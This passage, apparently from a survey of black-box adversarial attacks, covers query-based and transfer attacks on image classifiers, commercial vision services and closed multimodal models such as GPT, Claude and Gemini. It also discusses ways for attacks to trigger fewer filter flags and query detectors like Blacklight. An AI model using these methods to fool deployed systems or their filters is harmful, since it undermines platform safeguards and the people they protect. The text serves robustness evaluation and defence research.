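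MIM cannot adapt to unknown preprocessing in this way without sending queries. In the JPEG test by Uesato and colleagues, examples made on the classifier without compression still reduced the complete system's accuracy to 15%. However, the surrogate in that test was the target's own classifier, so examples made on a different model would probably reduce accuracy less.

### Random answers

A target may return different outputs for the same picture because it adds noise as a defence, crops at random, or passes queries to several slightly different models. This makes HopSkipJump unreliable, because one wrong output can lead its binary search to the wrong result. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a 26-query search has a 26% chance of being error-free.

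The probes themselves tolerate errors much better. By the formula of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, an error rate of e multiplies the useful part of the average by 1 − 2e, so the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many probes for the same accuracy, which is 23% more at an error rate of 5% and 56% more at 10%.

Errors that depend on the position of the picture are harder to deal with. If the target adds noise to each input before classifying it, the sharp boundary becomes a band. The chance of a wrong label rises gradually across the band, and the boundary is where it passes 50%. If a probe in the right direction raises this chance only to 51%, its label is almost random. A probe ten times as long would raise the chance to about 60%, and the attacker would need only a hundredth as many probes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues lengthened the probes for this reason.

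PopSkipJump also replaces the binary search. It assumes that the chance of a wrong label follows an S-shaped curve along the line to the original, with three unknowns: the midpoint's position, the steepness and the error rate far from the boundary. It starts with a probability distribution over these unknowns, queries the point expected to give the most information about them, and updates the distribution after each query. The search stops when ten more queries would save fewer than ten probes later. The attack then uses the estimated curve to calculate how many probes it needs to match the accuracy HopSkipJump has on a target without errors.

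Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on 500 MNIST digits, replacing a fixed share of the target's labels with random other ones. The distances below are medians, relative to HopSkipJump without errors:

| Attack | No errors | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | Median queries at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 13,333 |
| HopSkipJump, majority of three answers | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 42,009 |
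| PopSkipJump | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 17,856 |

Replacing 5% of the labels raised PopSkipJump's query count by 25% from the 14,270 it needed without errors, close to what the formula predicts. Replacing 10% raised the count to 17,931, well below the prediction. A likely reason is that when a label is already wrong, its random replacement is usually wrong too, which makes no difference to an untargeted attack.

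PopSkipJump also worked against random cropping, added noise and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that such defences offer almost no extra robustness against label-only attacks. This holds only if the attacker can make enough queries, and at high noise levels PopSkipJump may need a million. The researchers used the target's true probabilities to move each result exactly onto the boundary before measuring its distance. A real attacker cannot do this and would need further queries to check that the example usually works.

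SPSA was designed for noisy measurements, and averaging over many random directions reduces both the noise in the scores and the attack's own sampling error. On a linear score, if the random error in a score difference is typically as large as the difference, SPSA needs about twice as many directions for the same accuracy. Noise does not affect how MIM makes its examples, but a single answer no longer shows whether an example works, so the evaluator has to send each example several times and report how often it succeeds.

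### Time and money

According to Chen and colleagues, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. The next table converts query budgets into time at that rate, and into cost at Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand queries. Prices and quotas change, so the table gives only the order of magnitude.

| Attack on one picture | Queries | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
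| MIM, checking the finished example | 1 | under a second | under 1 cent |
| HopSkipJump, short run | 1,000 | 33 seconds | $2.40 |
| HopSkipJump, original limit | 25,000 | 14 minutes | $60 |
| SPSA, one step at the original settings | 16,384 | 9 minutes | $39 |
| SPSA, 100 steps | 1,638,400 | 15 hours | $3,932 |
| PopSkipJump, very noisy target | 1,000,000 | 9 hours | $2,400 |

Such a limit hardly hinders an attacker who wants to fool a service with one particular picture, but it matters much more to an evaluator who wants a precise success rate. Running HopSkipJump on 1,000 pictures with 25,000 queries each would take almost ten days and cost $60,000. Evaluators who own the target can avoid this delay and cost by testing a copy on their own machines, provided the copy includes the service's preprocessing.

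### Queries that trigger a filter

The table treats all queries alike. This is reasonable for a service that sells image labels, but not for a filter that looks for forbidden content. When someone uploads a harmless photograph, the platform simply publishes it. When the filter flags an upload, the platform may restrict or close the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore count the two kinds of query separately:

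cost = total queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c_flagged

Here c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged the additional cost of one that the filter catches. Debenedetti and colleagues measured both counts on an ImageNet ResNet-50, treating the true class of each picture as the forbidden one. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reach an ℓ2 distance of 10 or an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255:

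| Attack | Norm | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

HopSkipJump cannot easily avoid flagged queries. In the ℓ2 test, it used 93% of its queries as probes, which are most informative when about half fall on each side of the boundary. When the target is a filter, one side is the forbidden class, so probes that land there can be flagged.

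Platforms publish little about their filters, so the harm a flagged query does to an attacker is uncertain. In 2023, Facebook's rules restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let a user upload 1,000 photographs to one album. From these and similar rules at Twitter, Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged query should count 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. HopSkipJump's 953 flagged queries for a single picture would be enough for 136 one-day restrictions, at seven violations each.

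They also designed attacks that make fewer flagged queries but more ordinary ones. This trade is favourable for RayS, which makes less than half as many flagged queries for two to three times as many queries in total. For HopSkipJump, the change cuts flagged queries by a factor of 1.56 but multiplies unflagged ones by about 1,400, to 1.1 million per picture. By their cost formula, this lowers the total cost only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one, which is within their estimated range but far from certain. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises such attacks for ignoring the cost of unflagged queries, and proposes label-only attacks that adjust to the cost ratio.

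SPSA does worse than HopSkipJump by this measure. It starts at or near the original picture, so the filter flags nearly every query until the attack has nearly succeeded. At the original settings, the first step alone could produce 16,384 flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues also doubt that any security filter would return scores. MIM triggers no flags while making its example, and at most one when the attacker uploads it. An attacker who first trains a surrogate on the filter's outputs loses part of this advantage, because the training set needs both forbidden and permitted pictures.

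### Detecting near-duplicate queries

A service can also try to detect an attack from its queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes keeping a history of past queries and checking whether a sequence of them looks like the search for an adversarial example. Ordinary users rarely send even two almost identical pictures, whereas SPSA and HopSkipJump send thousands.

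The difficulty is speed. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, found that comparing one ImageNet picture directly with a million earlier ones took 23 minutes. Their detector instead reduces each picture to a short fingerprint:

1. Round every value to coarse steps of 50 brightness levels.
2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 50 neighbouring values, which gives 150,479 overlapping runs for an ImageNet picture.
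3. Convert each run into a number with a one-way hash function, which uses a secret value so that outsiders cannot predict the result.
4. Keep the 50 highest numbers as the fingerprint.
5. Reject the query if more than 25 of these numbers match the fingerprint of any earlier query.

Two nearly identical pictures have nearly the same runs, so they produce nearly the same 50 numbers. Fingerprints for a million queries take about 2 gigabytes, and search time stays almost constant as the collection grows.

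HopSkipJump's short probes are easy to detect this way. At a distance of 9.75, about nine probes in ten would leave every coarsely rounded value unchanged, so their fingerprints would be identical. The attack's early queries also quickly become similar, because each step of the binary search moves half as far as the one before.

Li, Shan and colleagues ran targeted versions of five attacks on 50 ImageNet pictures. The detector caught every attack before it succeeded:

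| Attack | Information used | Share of queries detected | Average queries before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 97.6% | 3 |
| ECO (a search without gradient estimates) | Scores | 99.9% | 2 |
| NES, label-only version | Labels | 95.2% | 6 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 98.3% | 7 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 94.9% | 48 |

Hiding the scores makes little difference to detection, since attacks with and without access to scores both have to compare nearby images. SPSA was not among the five attacks tested. NES is the most similar method, but the two use different step sizes, so the NES result is only a rough guide to how SPSA would do.

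The share of queries detected matters more than how early the first one is detected, because an attacker whose account is closed can continue from another. Blacklight therefore compares all queries regardless of who sent them. Without Blacklight, the median HopSkipJump attack took 12,625 queries. If the service rejected 98.3% of them, the attacker would get about 215 answers, fewer than the attack normally uses in its first two iterations. When Blacklight rejected every query it detected, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries.

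The earlier detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner cleared its history after each detection, on the assumption that closing the account would end the attack. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, it caught only 1.7% of HopSkipJump's queries, and attackers who kept switching accounts always succeeded. Blacklight caught 96.4% of the queries and stopped all of these attackers. It wrongly rejected fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures, which could still mean hundreds of wrong rejections a day on a service that receives a million queries a day.

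Researchers have since evaded detectors of this kind, so a high detection rate against standard attacks does not mean that a service is safe from attackers who expect a detector.

Blacklight does not detect MIM, because the service receives only the finished example, with no near-duplicate to compare it to. Li, Shan and colleagues left transfer attacks to other defences, arguing that these attacks had low success rates and that ensemble adversarial training could stop them. The first argument is much weaker than it was in 2020, because newer transfer attacks such as OPS fool undefended classifiers nearly every time at a budget of 16/255.

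## Tests on commercial services

Researchers who test a commercial service cannot see its weights, and they usually do not know how it resizes a picture or when the company replaces the model. The service may use labels that differ from ImageNet's, or return sentences instead, so researchers have to decide what counts as a wrong answer before they can report a success rate.

### Transfer to four image services

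*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (April 2022) tested adversarial examples on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. It used 20 pictures from each of ten ImageNet classes and combined nine attacks with different surrogates, which gave 180 settings and 36,000 examples. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.1, or 25.5 brightness levels, and mild noise was already visible at that size.

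The services returned lists of labels with confidence scores. For one picture of a baseball, Amazon's service gave "Sports" 91.7%, "Sphere" 86.7% and "Baseball" 78.9%. Checking only the top label would have counted this answer as an error, so the researchers listed the labels they accepted for each class on each service. They counted an example as misclassified if none of these labels scored above a confidence threshold. They set the threshold at 50% for Google and Amazon and at 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which gave many labels low scores.

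The table shows misclassification rates for examples made on ResNet surrogates. The last two columns are calculated from the study's regression, which assumes that an attack adds the same number of percentage points on every service.

| Service | Average of nine attacks | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23% | 18% | 30% |
| Baidu | 19% | 14% | 27% |
| Amazon | 7% | 2% | 14% |
| Alibaba | 6% | 1% | 14% |

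DeepFool looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, and such small changes rarely transfer. Most of the 18% of pictures counted as errors for DeepFool on Google were probably ones that the service would have got wrong anyway, or to which it gave a reasonable label missing from the researchers' list. If so, FGSM itself caused errors on about 12% of the pictures rather than 30%. Differences between services may also come from these ordinary errors, and the researchers warn against using their results to rank the companies.

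Random changes of 0.1 to every value fooled Baidu's service 36.7% of the time and Alibaba's 25.4%. Both rates are higher than those for FGSM in the table, so a success at this budget is weak evidence that the surrogate's gradient transferred. In a separate regression for VGG networks, a better surrogate, VGG-16, raised FGSM's success rate to about 42% on Baidu's service and 30% on Alibaba's.

Several laboratory findings about surrogates did not hold for commercial services. ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did about equally well, although earlier work had favoured simple surrogates. Among the VGG networks, the 16-layer version beat both shallower and deeper ones by about eight points. Pretraining on all of ImageNet made the surrogates roughly five points more accurate, but their adversarial examples caused slightly fewer errors. The researchers found no architecture that was best overall,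 although their regressions favour VGG-16 when the attack is FGSM.

They also tested whether an adversarial example transfers better when the surrogate gives the wrong class a much higher logit than any other class. Requiring a larger gap did not reliably help on Amazon's or Baidu's service. A large gap in probability was a better predictor of success, perhaps because multiplying all of a network's logits by ten widens every logit gap without changing any predicted label.

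MIM was not among the nine attacks, so the study does not show whether momentum helps on these services. The closest comparison is between FGSM and a ten-step PGD without its random start, which is almost the same as I-FGSM. FGSM beat this PGD by 7 points with ResNet surrogates and by 15 with VGG surrogates. MIM would probably have beaten PGD too, since momentum increases the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation and success on these services rose with that norm, but it is unclear whether MIM would also have beaten FGSM.

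The researchers also counted how often the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate. The average was between 3% and 10%, which they take as evidence that targeted attacks can transfer to real services. This standard is easier to meet than the usual one for a targeted attack, because most of the examples had no label chosen in advance, and a match counted even if the service also returned the correct label. Attacks designed to be targeted did worse on this measure than most untargeted ones.

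### Label-only queries to image services

Liu and colleagues tested their January 2026 label-only attack on Imagga, Google Cloud Vision, Tencent and Baidu, using pictures chosen at random from ImageNet. Because queries were expensive, they compared it with only one earlier attack, ADBA, which also searches for the signs of the change. The table gives success rates, with the median number of queries per successful attack in brackets:

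| Service | ADBA, ε = 0.05 | New attack, ε = 0.05 | ADBA, ε = 0.1 | New attack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% (61) | 100% (23) | 99% (41) | 100% (16) |
| Google | 53% (26) | 100% (21) | 68% (24) | 100% (15) |
| Tencent | 33% (25) | 75% (23) | 56% (33) | 97% (17) |
| Baidu | 65% (25) | 90% (21) | 80% (24) | 99% (16) |

The new attack needs few queries because it starts close to the decision boundary. It divides the picture into small blocks, measures how much each spatial frequency varies from block to block, and generates noise with the same frequency profile. It then moves each input value up or down according to the sign of the noise. Against a ResNet-50, the median distance at which this pattern changed the label was 0.069, compared with 0.318 for uniform random noise. The attack uses its remaining queries to flip the signs of groups of values and shrink the change.

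With a budget of 0.1, more than half of the starting patterns would therefore fool that ResNet-50 before the search flipped any signs. If the services behave similarly, the right-hand columns mainly measure how easily structured noise fools them. The results for 0.05 are better evidence that the search itself works.

Liu and colleagues do not give a separate picture count for this test. Their laboratory tests used 200 pictures, which allows success rates in steps of half a percentage point, but every rate for the services is a whole number, so the sample may have been only 100. Even with no failures in 100 pictures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. They also do not mention a list of accepted labels. If a service's top label changed from "Baseball" to "Sports", a strict comparison would count the attack as successful even though the new label was still correct.

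Liu and colleagues tested HopSkipJump only in the laboratory. Against a ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, it succeeded on 15% of pictures within 100 queries and 21% within 5,000, compared with 66% and 100% for their new attack. The 5,000-query result is suspiciously low. In the original tests of HopSkipJump on the same architecture, its median ℓ∞ distance after 5,000 queries was 4.3/255, or 0.017, so more than half of its examples were well within the 0.05 limit. Liu and colleagues adjusted its number of probes to suit very short runs, which may have worsened its results in longer ones.

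HopSkipJump would still be at a disadvantage on the live services because, with its usual settings, the first iteration alone uses 100 probes, more than any median query count in the table.

Neither study used SPSA. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues fooled Google Cloud Vision with NES, a closely related method, using the scores in the service's list of top labels. They demonstrated the attack on individual pictures and did not measure a success rate.

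### Closed multimodal models

A multimodal model takes a picture and a question and answers in text. Most attacks on closed models of this kind are targeted, meaning they alter a source picture so that the model describes a different, target picture. For example, the model might describe an altered photograph of a dog as a bus on a city street.

The usual surrogate is CLIP, an open model that turns pictures and sentences into vectors and gives a picture and its caption similar ones. The attacker changes the source picture until its vector is close to that of the target picture, and hopes that the closed model's image encoder will also give the two pictures similar vectors.

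Query-based attacks are less common against commercial services. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *SGHA-Attack* that these attacks are often impractical for large vision-language models because responses are slow and queries cost money. SPSA would also need a score, which an attacker could get by rating how closely each answer matches the target description. However, a small change to the picture might leave the wording unchanged, and random variation in the wording would add noise to the ratings.

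In a 2025 paper, Li, Zhao and colleagues claimed that their attack, M-Attack, succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. M-Attack uses several surrogate models to match randomly cropped and resized parts of the source picture to the target picture.

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, reran M-Attack on newer models, along with its successor M-Attack-V2 and their own FRA-Attack. They used 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures, three CLIP surrogates and a budget of 16/255. All three attacks ran for 300 steps with MIM's update. The table gives success rates in percent:

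| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | FRA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0 | 41.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4 | 37.9 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2 | 64.5 | 76.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.1 | 62.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.9 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8 | 47.5 | 50.8 |

FRA-Attack compares the two pictures by the fine variation in the surrogate's features, and filters the gradient before MIM accumulates it. The filter multiplies each frequency component by (1 − d)^1.5, where d runs from 0 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. A component halfway up the scale keeps 35% of its strength.

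M-Attack's rates are far below 90%, but they don't refute the original claim because the two tests have no model in common. FRA-Attack clearly beats M-Attack-V2 on the Claude models, but its lead on the two Gemini models is 1.5 and 3.3 points, which could be chance with 1,000 pairs. Yuan and colleagues switched off a part of M-Attack-V2 that collects extra target pictures, so the full version may do better than it does in the table.

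### Judging a text answer

To judge success, Yuan and colleagues had the model under attack describe both the adversarial picture and the target picture. Using the same model for both should reduce the effect of differences in style between models. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a success.

The success rate depends on the threshold. M-Attack's average rating on GPT-5.4 was 0.268, and its success rate was 23.4% at a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 would have given the same rate or a higher one, but the average does not show how much higher. An answer can also receive a high rating when the model still recognises the original content. If the original image shows a dog and the target is a bus, the judge might accept "a dog beside a red bus".

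Results for Gemma 3 27B, an open model in the same study, suggest that some successes do not come from the attack. Four older attacks succeeded on at most 2% of pairs for every other model, but on 9% to 16% for Gemma. Gemma's descriptions of different pictures may resemble one another, or GPT-4o may rate them too generously. Either explanation is more likely than Gemma being unusually easy to fool, because FRA-Attack succeeded less often on it (28%) than on any other model. Running the same test with unaltered source pictures would show how many of these successes occur without an attack.

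Untargeted attacks raise a different problem, because a model can describe the same picture correctly in many ways. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) formally defines success as an answer that differs from the correct one. Taken literally, this definition would count a harmless change of wording as a success. A judge therefore has to decide whether the new answer is wrong, for instance because it leaves out the main object.

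Their attack, which they tested on open and commercial models, also limits the average change per pixel rather than the maximum, and it concentrates the change on the parts of the picture that a caption mentions. If half of the total change is spread evenly over the whole picture and the other half over a region covering a fifth of it, pixels in that region can change by three times the stated ε. A success rate at "16/255" under this rule is therefore not comparable with one under an ordinary ℓ∞ limit.

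### Momentum against closed models

Yuan and colleagues also ran their attack with different optimisers. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Optimiser | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No momentum | 33 | 56 | 25 | 38.0 |
| MIM, μ = 1 | 43 | 82 | 55 | 60.0 |
| PGD with Adam | 45 | 74 | 51 | 56.7 |

The rates are whole numbers, and those for MIM differ from the 1,000-pair results, so this test probably used about 100 pairs. Even with so few pairs, the improvements of 26 points on Claude and 30 on Gemini are too large to be chance. The 10-point improvement on GPT-5.4 could be chance, as could the differences between MIM and Adam, which also keeps a running average of past gradients. Some form of momentum therefore helped, but the test does not show that MIM's version is the best.

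Yuan and colleagues label the attack without momentum "FGSM", which normally means a single step. They presumably kept the 300 steps, since they describe the comparison as removing momentum. If they used only one, the differences in the table would reflect both momentum and the extra steps. They also do not report the ℓ2 norms of the changes, so momentum may have helped partly by making the changes larger.

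The number of surrogates mattered even more. With one CLIP encoder instead of three, FRA-Attack succeeded 6% of the time on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash, an average of 14%. An evaluator who ran MIM on a single surrogate would therefore have judged these models much safer than they were.

Other attacks from 2026 use past gradients differently or not at all. *SGHA-Attack*, from February, computes a new gradient at each step, with no decay factor or running sum. It replaces the single target picture with several generated pictures of the same target and compares them with the source at several layers of the surrogate. *SGHA-Attack* reports better transfer to open and commercial models than earlier methods, so momentum is not essential for a competitive attack.

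*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 and 3.1, and Claude 4.6 and 4.7 through the companies' official interfaces. The attack starts with the target picture reduced to 56 × 56 pixels and later uses 112 × 112 and 224 × 224 versions. The tests used five surrogates and 1,000 pairs of pictures, again with a language model as the judge. The paper reports better results than seven earlier attacks, including M-Attack.

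The attack kept the budget at 16/255 but took 300 steps of 1/255 each. MIM's original rule, α = ε/T, would make each step about 19 times smaller. With the longer steps, an input value can reach its limit after 16 steps in the same direction and still move back later. An evaluator who used MIM's original step size would therefore be testing a different method.

*Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) proposes an attack that tries many randomly weighted combinations of past gradients and keeps those that give a higher loss than the unaltered picture. After a few steps most combinations probably pass this test, since the current picture already has a higher loss than the original. The attack then computes new gradients at the points it has kept and adds up the signs of those gradients. The researchers designed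 it for open models that match pictures with text, such as CLIP, and do not present it as an attack on a particular closed service.

### Failed attacks and newer versions

Yuan and colleagues ran four older attacks against GPT-5.4, and all four failed on every one of the first 100 pairs. This suggests that each attack's success rate is below about 3%. They also tested FRA-Attack on the same model with the same ℓ∞ limit, and it succeeded 44.5% of the time. The failures therefore reflected the weakness of the older attacks, and an evaluator who ran only those would have overestimated the model's robustness.

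Newer versions are not always harder to fool. M-Attack did about equally well on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but its success rate was 16 points lower on Gemini 3 Flash than on Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer generations of all the closed models in these tests, including the three in the 2025 claim. The published rates do not apply to the newer models, though an attacker can reuse the methods and even the images already made with them.

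Models also change without a new name. According to *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Amazon has said that its image service continues to learn from new data, so the same picture may get a different answer a month later. A version number such as GPT-5.4 helps an evaluator identify the model, but the company may still change how it processes pictures before they reach the model. An evaluator can repeat queries on the same day to measure how much the answers vary by chance, but this cannot show whether a later difference comes from the model, the preprocessing or a filter.

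The reason an attack succeeds is even harder to establish from outside. All three attacks in the first comparison did much better on the Claude models than on the GPT models. This may be because Claude's image encoder is more like CLIP, because its preprocessing removes less of the change, or because Claude's descriptions are easier for GPT-4o to match. Yuan and colleagues suggest that different models focus on the same parts of a picture and that FRA-Attack exploits this, but they could not look inside the closed models to check.

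Measurements on open models raise doubts about this explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared the fifth of image patches most important for a CLIP encoder with the fifth most important for LLaVA, an open multimodal model that itself uses CLIP. Patches in both sets made up 11.2% of the patches in either set, close to the 11.1% expected if both sets were chosen at random. The two models may still share features that these importance maps do not capture, but the result does not support a shared focus.

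Yuan and colleagues also tested versions of the closed models that reason at length before answering. The success rate changed by less than three percentage points, from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. They conclude that the attack corrupts what the model perceives, so later reasoning cannot repair the answer. This is plausible, but the models were only asked to describe a picture, which does little to prompt scrutiny of the image. Asking them to look for signs of tampering, or to compare the picture with other evidence, would better test whether reasoning helps.

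## Surveys, official guidance and incident records

Researchers decide how much access to give the attacker in an experiment, but a real attacker may have more access, less access or a different kind. To look for such mismatches, Suya and colleagues collected black-box attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2023. They searched the leading security, machine-learning and computer-vision conferences for words such as "transfer" and "query", then followed references and later citations. They found 164 attacks, 102 of them from major security and machine-learning conferences.

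### Crowded and empty kinds of access

Suya and colleagues sorted the attacks by what the target returns and by what data the attacker starts with. "Enough" data means enough to train a useful model. The table counts the papers they list for each combination, and a few papers appear more than once:

| Overlap with the target's training data | Amount of data | No queries | Labels | Top few scores | All scores |
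|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Too little or none | 14 | 22 | 1 | 27 |
| None | Enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | Too little or none | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial | Enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete | Too little or none | 60 | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| Complete | Enough | 16 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Half of the 24 combinations have no papers. The one with the most papers, 60, includes MIM, where attackers can use a pretrained surrogate instead of their own data. HopSkipJump is among the 22 label-only attacks that need no data.

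Suya and colleagues think the most realistic case is perhaps an attacker with plenty of loosely related data, because anyone can collect pictures from the internet but few can sample a company's private training set. None of the 164 attacks was designed for this case. Their table lists only one attack for settings where the attacker sees just the top few scores, the NES variant by Ilyas and colleagues, although commercial services often return such a list.

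An empty combination means only that the survey covers no attack designed to exploit the extra knowledge. The target may still be vulnerable, because an attacker with extra data can ignore it and run HopSkipJump.

To test whether methods from heavily studied settings carry over to others, Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a target that returns only its top class and that class's score. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries per image, the adapted attack clearly beat the NES variant but mostly did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label. An attacker can always ignore the score, so the best possible attack with scores is at least as strong as the best one without them. The adapted attack must therefore be wasting information. Testing such a service only with attacks designed to use the top class's score would underestimate the risk.

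### Equal knowledge and harder targets

A new attack can look better than an old one just because it has more resources. ODS-RGF, a score-based attack from 2020, uses surrogates to choose its query directions, and its designers compared it with Square Attack, which had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates and ran it only on the images where a transfer attack had failed.

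| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | 100% | 117 |

The simple combination needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. Most of the reduction must come from transfer. If each image whose adversarial example transferred took one query and the rest took Square Attack's usual 2,317, an average of 117 would mean that about 95% transferred. The result therefore depends heavily on having surrogates that resemble the target.

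The choice of target can distort a comparison just as much. Djilani and colleagues object that researchers still test black-box attacks on small, undefended networks with large budgets. In their tests, the success rate of LGV, a strong transfer attack, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against a defence from 2020.

### Running time instead of iterations

Suya and colleagues argue that an attacker cares about time, whereas comparisons of transfer attacks usually give each attack the same number of iterations. They ran 11 targeted attacks based on I-FGSM against a DenseNet-201, first for 100 iterations and then for 30 minutes per batch of images.

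MIDI-FGSM adds random resizing and padding to MIM. With the same number of iterations, it did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, the spatial-momentum attack by Wang, Yan and Wei. But it ran nearly twice as fast and did better when both attacks had the same amount of time. Its success rate rose from under 20% at 40 iterations, the number used in the original targeted tests of MIM, to nearly 80% when it ran longer.

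An attacker cannot easily tell when to stop. Success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, long before success on the target levelled off. The surrogate's loss was no better a guide, because one untargeted attack against an adversarially trained Inception v3 did best after about ten iterations, but the loss kept rising long afterwards.

Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until the success rate stops rising. An evaluator who can query the target can do this, but an attacker without queries cannot see the success rate. Reporting the best iteration in hindsight therefore gives the attacker information that a transfer attack is not supposed to use. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the stopping point on other models first.

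### What the published guidance asks for

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) provides a checklist for testing defences. It recommends that evaluators assume the attacker knows how the defence works, even in a black-box test. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure when everything except a replaceable key is public.

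The checklist calls for at least one attack without gradients and at least one that uses only labels. For the first, Carlini and colleagues suggest ZOO, NES or SPSA. They say SPSA has broken many defences but is hard to tune. For the second, they suggest the Boundary Attack, since HopSkipJump did not appear until two months after their February 2019 version. Label-only attacks need more queries, but a defence is less likely to block them by accident, for instance by hiding or thresholding its scores.

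For transfer attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend a surrogate as similar to the defended model as possible, trained on the same data. The same network without its defence is a good start, and they also suggest an adversarially trained model and an ensemble. They recommend using examples that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence. MIM suits this because it keeps raising the surrogate's loss after the label has changed, rather than stopping at the surrogate's decision boundary.

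Some of the checks proposed by Carlini and colleagues reveal a badly run attack. If doubling the number of iterations raises the success rate, the original run was too short. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If SPSA still fails at that budget, the attack is faulty or badly configured. They warn against following the checks mechanically, since a useless defence could pass them all.

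The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy describes attacks more than it prescribes tests. It calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces open to ordinary users, and it divides query-based attacks into score-based and decision-based types. Its pages on black-box evasion and transfer mention HopSkipJump and natural evolution strategies, but not SPSA or MIM. They also describe Papernot and colleagues' substitute-training method as score-based, although it needs only labels.

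NIST adds that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but a query count means little without the perturbation distance, which NIST doesn't give. It also calls for testing defences against strong attacks adapted to them, and notes that researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had passed weaker tests.

### When a black-box attack beats a white-box one

An attacker who has a model's weights can still run HopSkipJump or SPSA on it, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box one. When a black-box attack finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, Carlini and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of gradient masking, although the gradient attack may have missed them because it was poorly tuned.

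Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks picture by picture, because average success rates can hide cases where one attack succeeds and another fails. For example, PGD and SPSA might each fool a model on 40 of 100 pictures. If they are the same 40, SPSA has found nothing new. But if PGD failed on 15 of SPSA's 40, the model is vulnerable on at least 55 pictures, and the evaluator should find out why PGD missed those 15.

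The comparison is fair only if both attacks use the same norm and budget. It also provides little information about randomized models, which Carlini and colleagues named in 2019 as the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail.

### What real attackers have done

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that simple tactics are enough for most real attackers. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

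They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, according to slides by Apruzzese and colleagues, though NIST gives the number as 4,600. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. From the rest, the researchers examined 100 evasive pages by hand and found cropping, masking and blurring but no sign of optimisation.

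This sample would miss some optimised attacks. Pages that the detector classifies with low confidence lie near its decision boundary, as do HopSkipJump's examples. A successful MIM example is more likely to lie well past the boundary, so the detector would accept the page without passing it to an analyst. Changes of one or two brightness levels would also be invisible in a screenshot.

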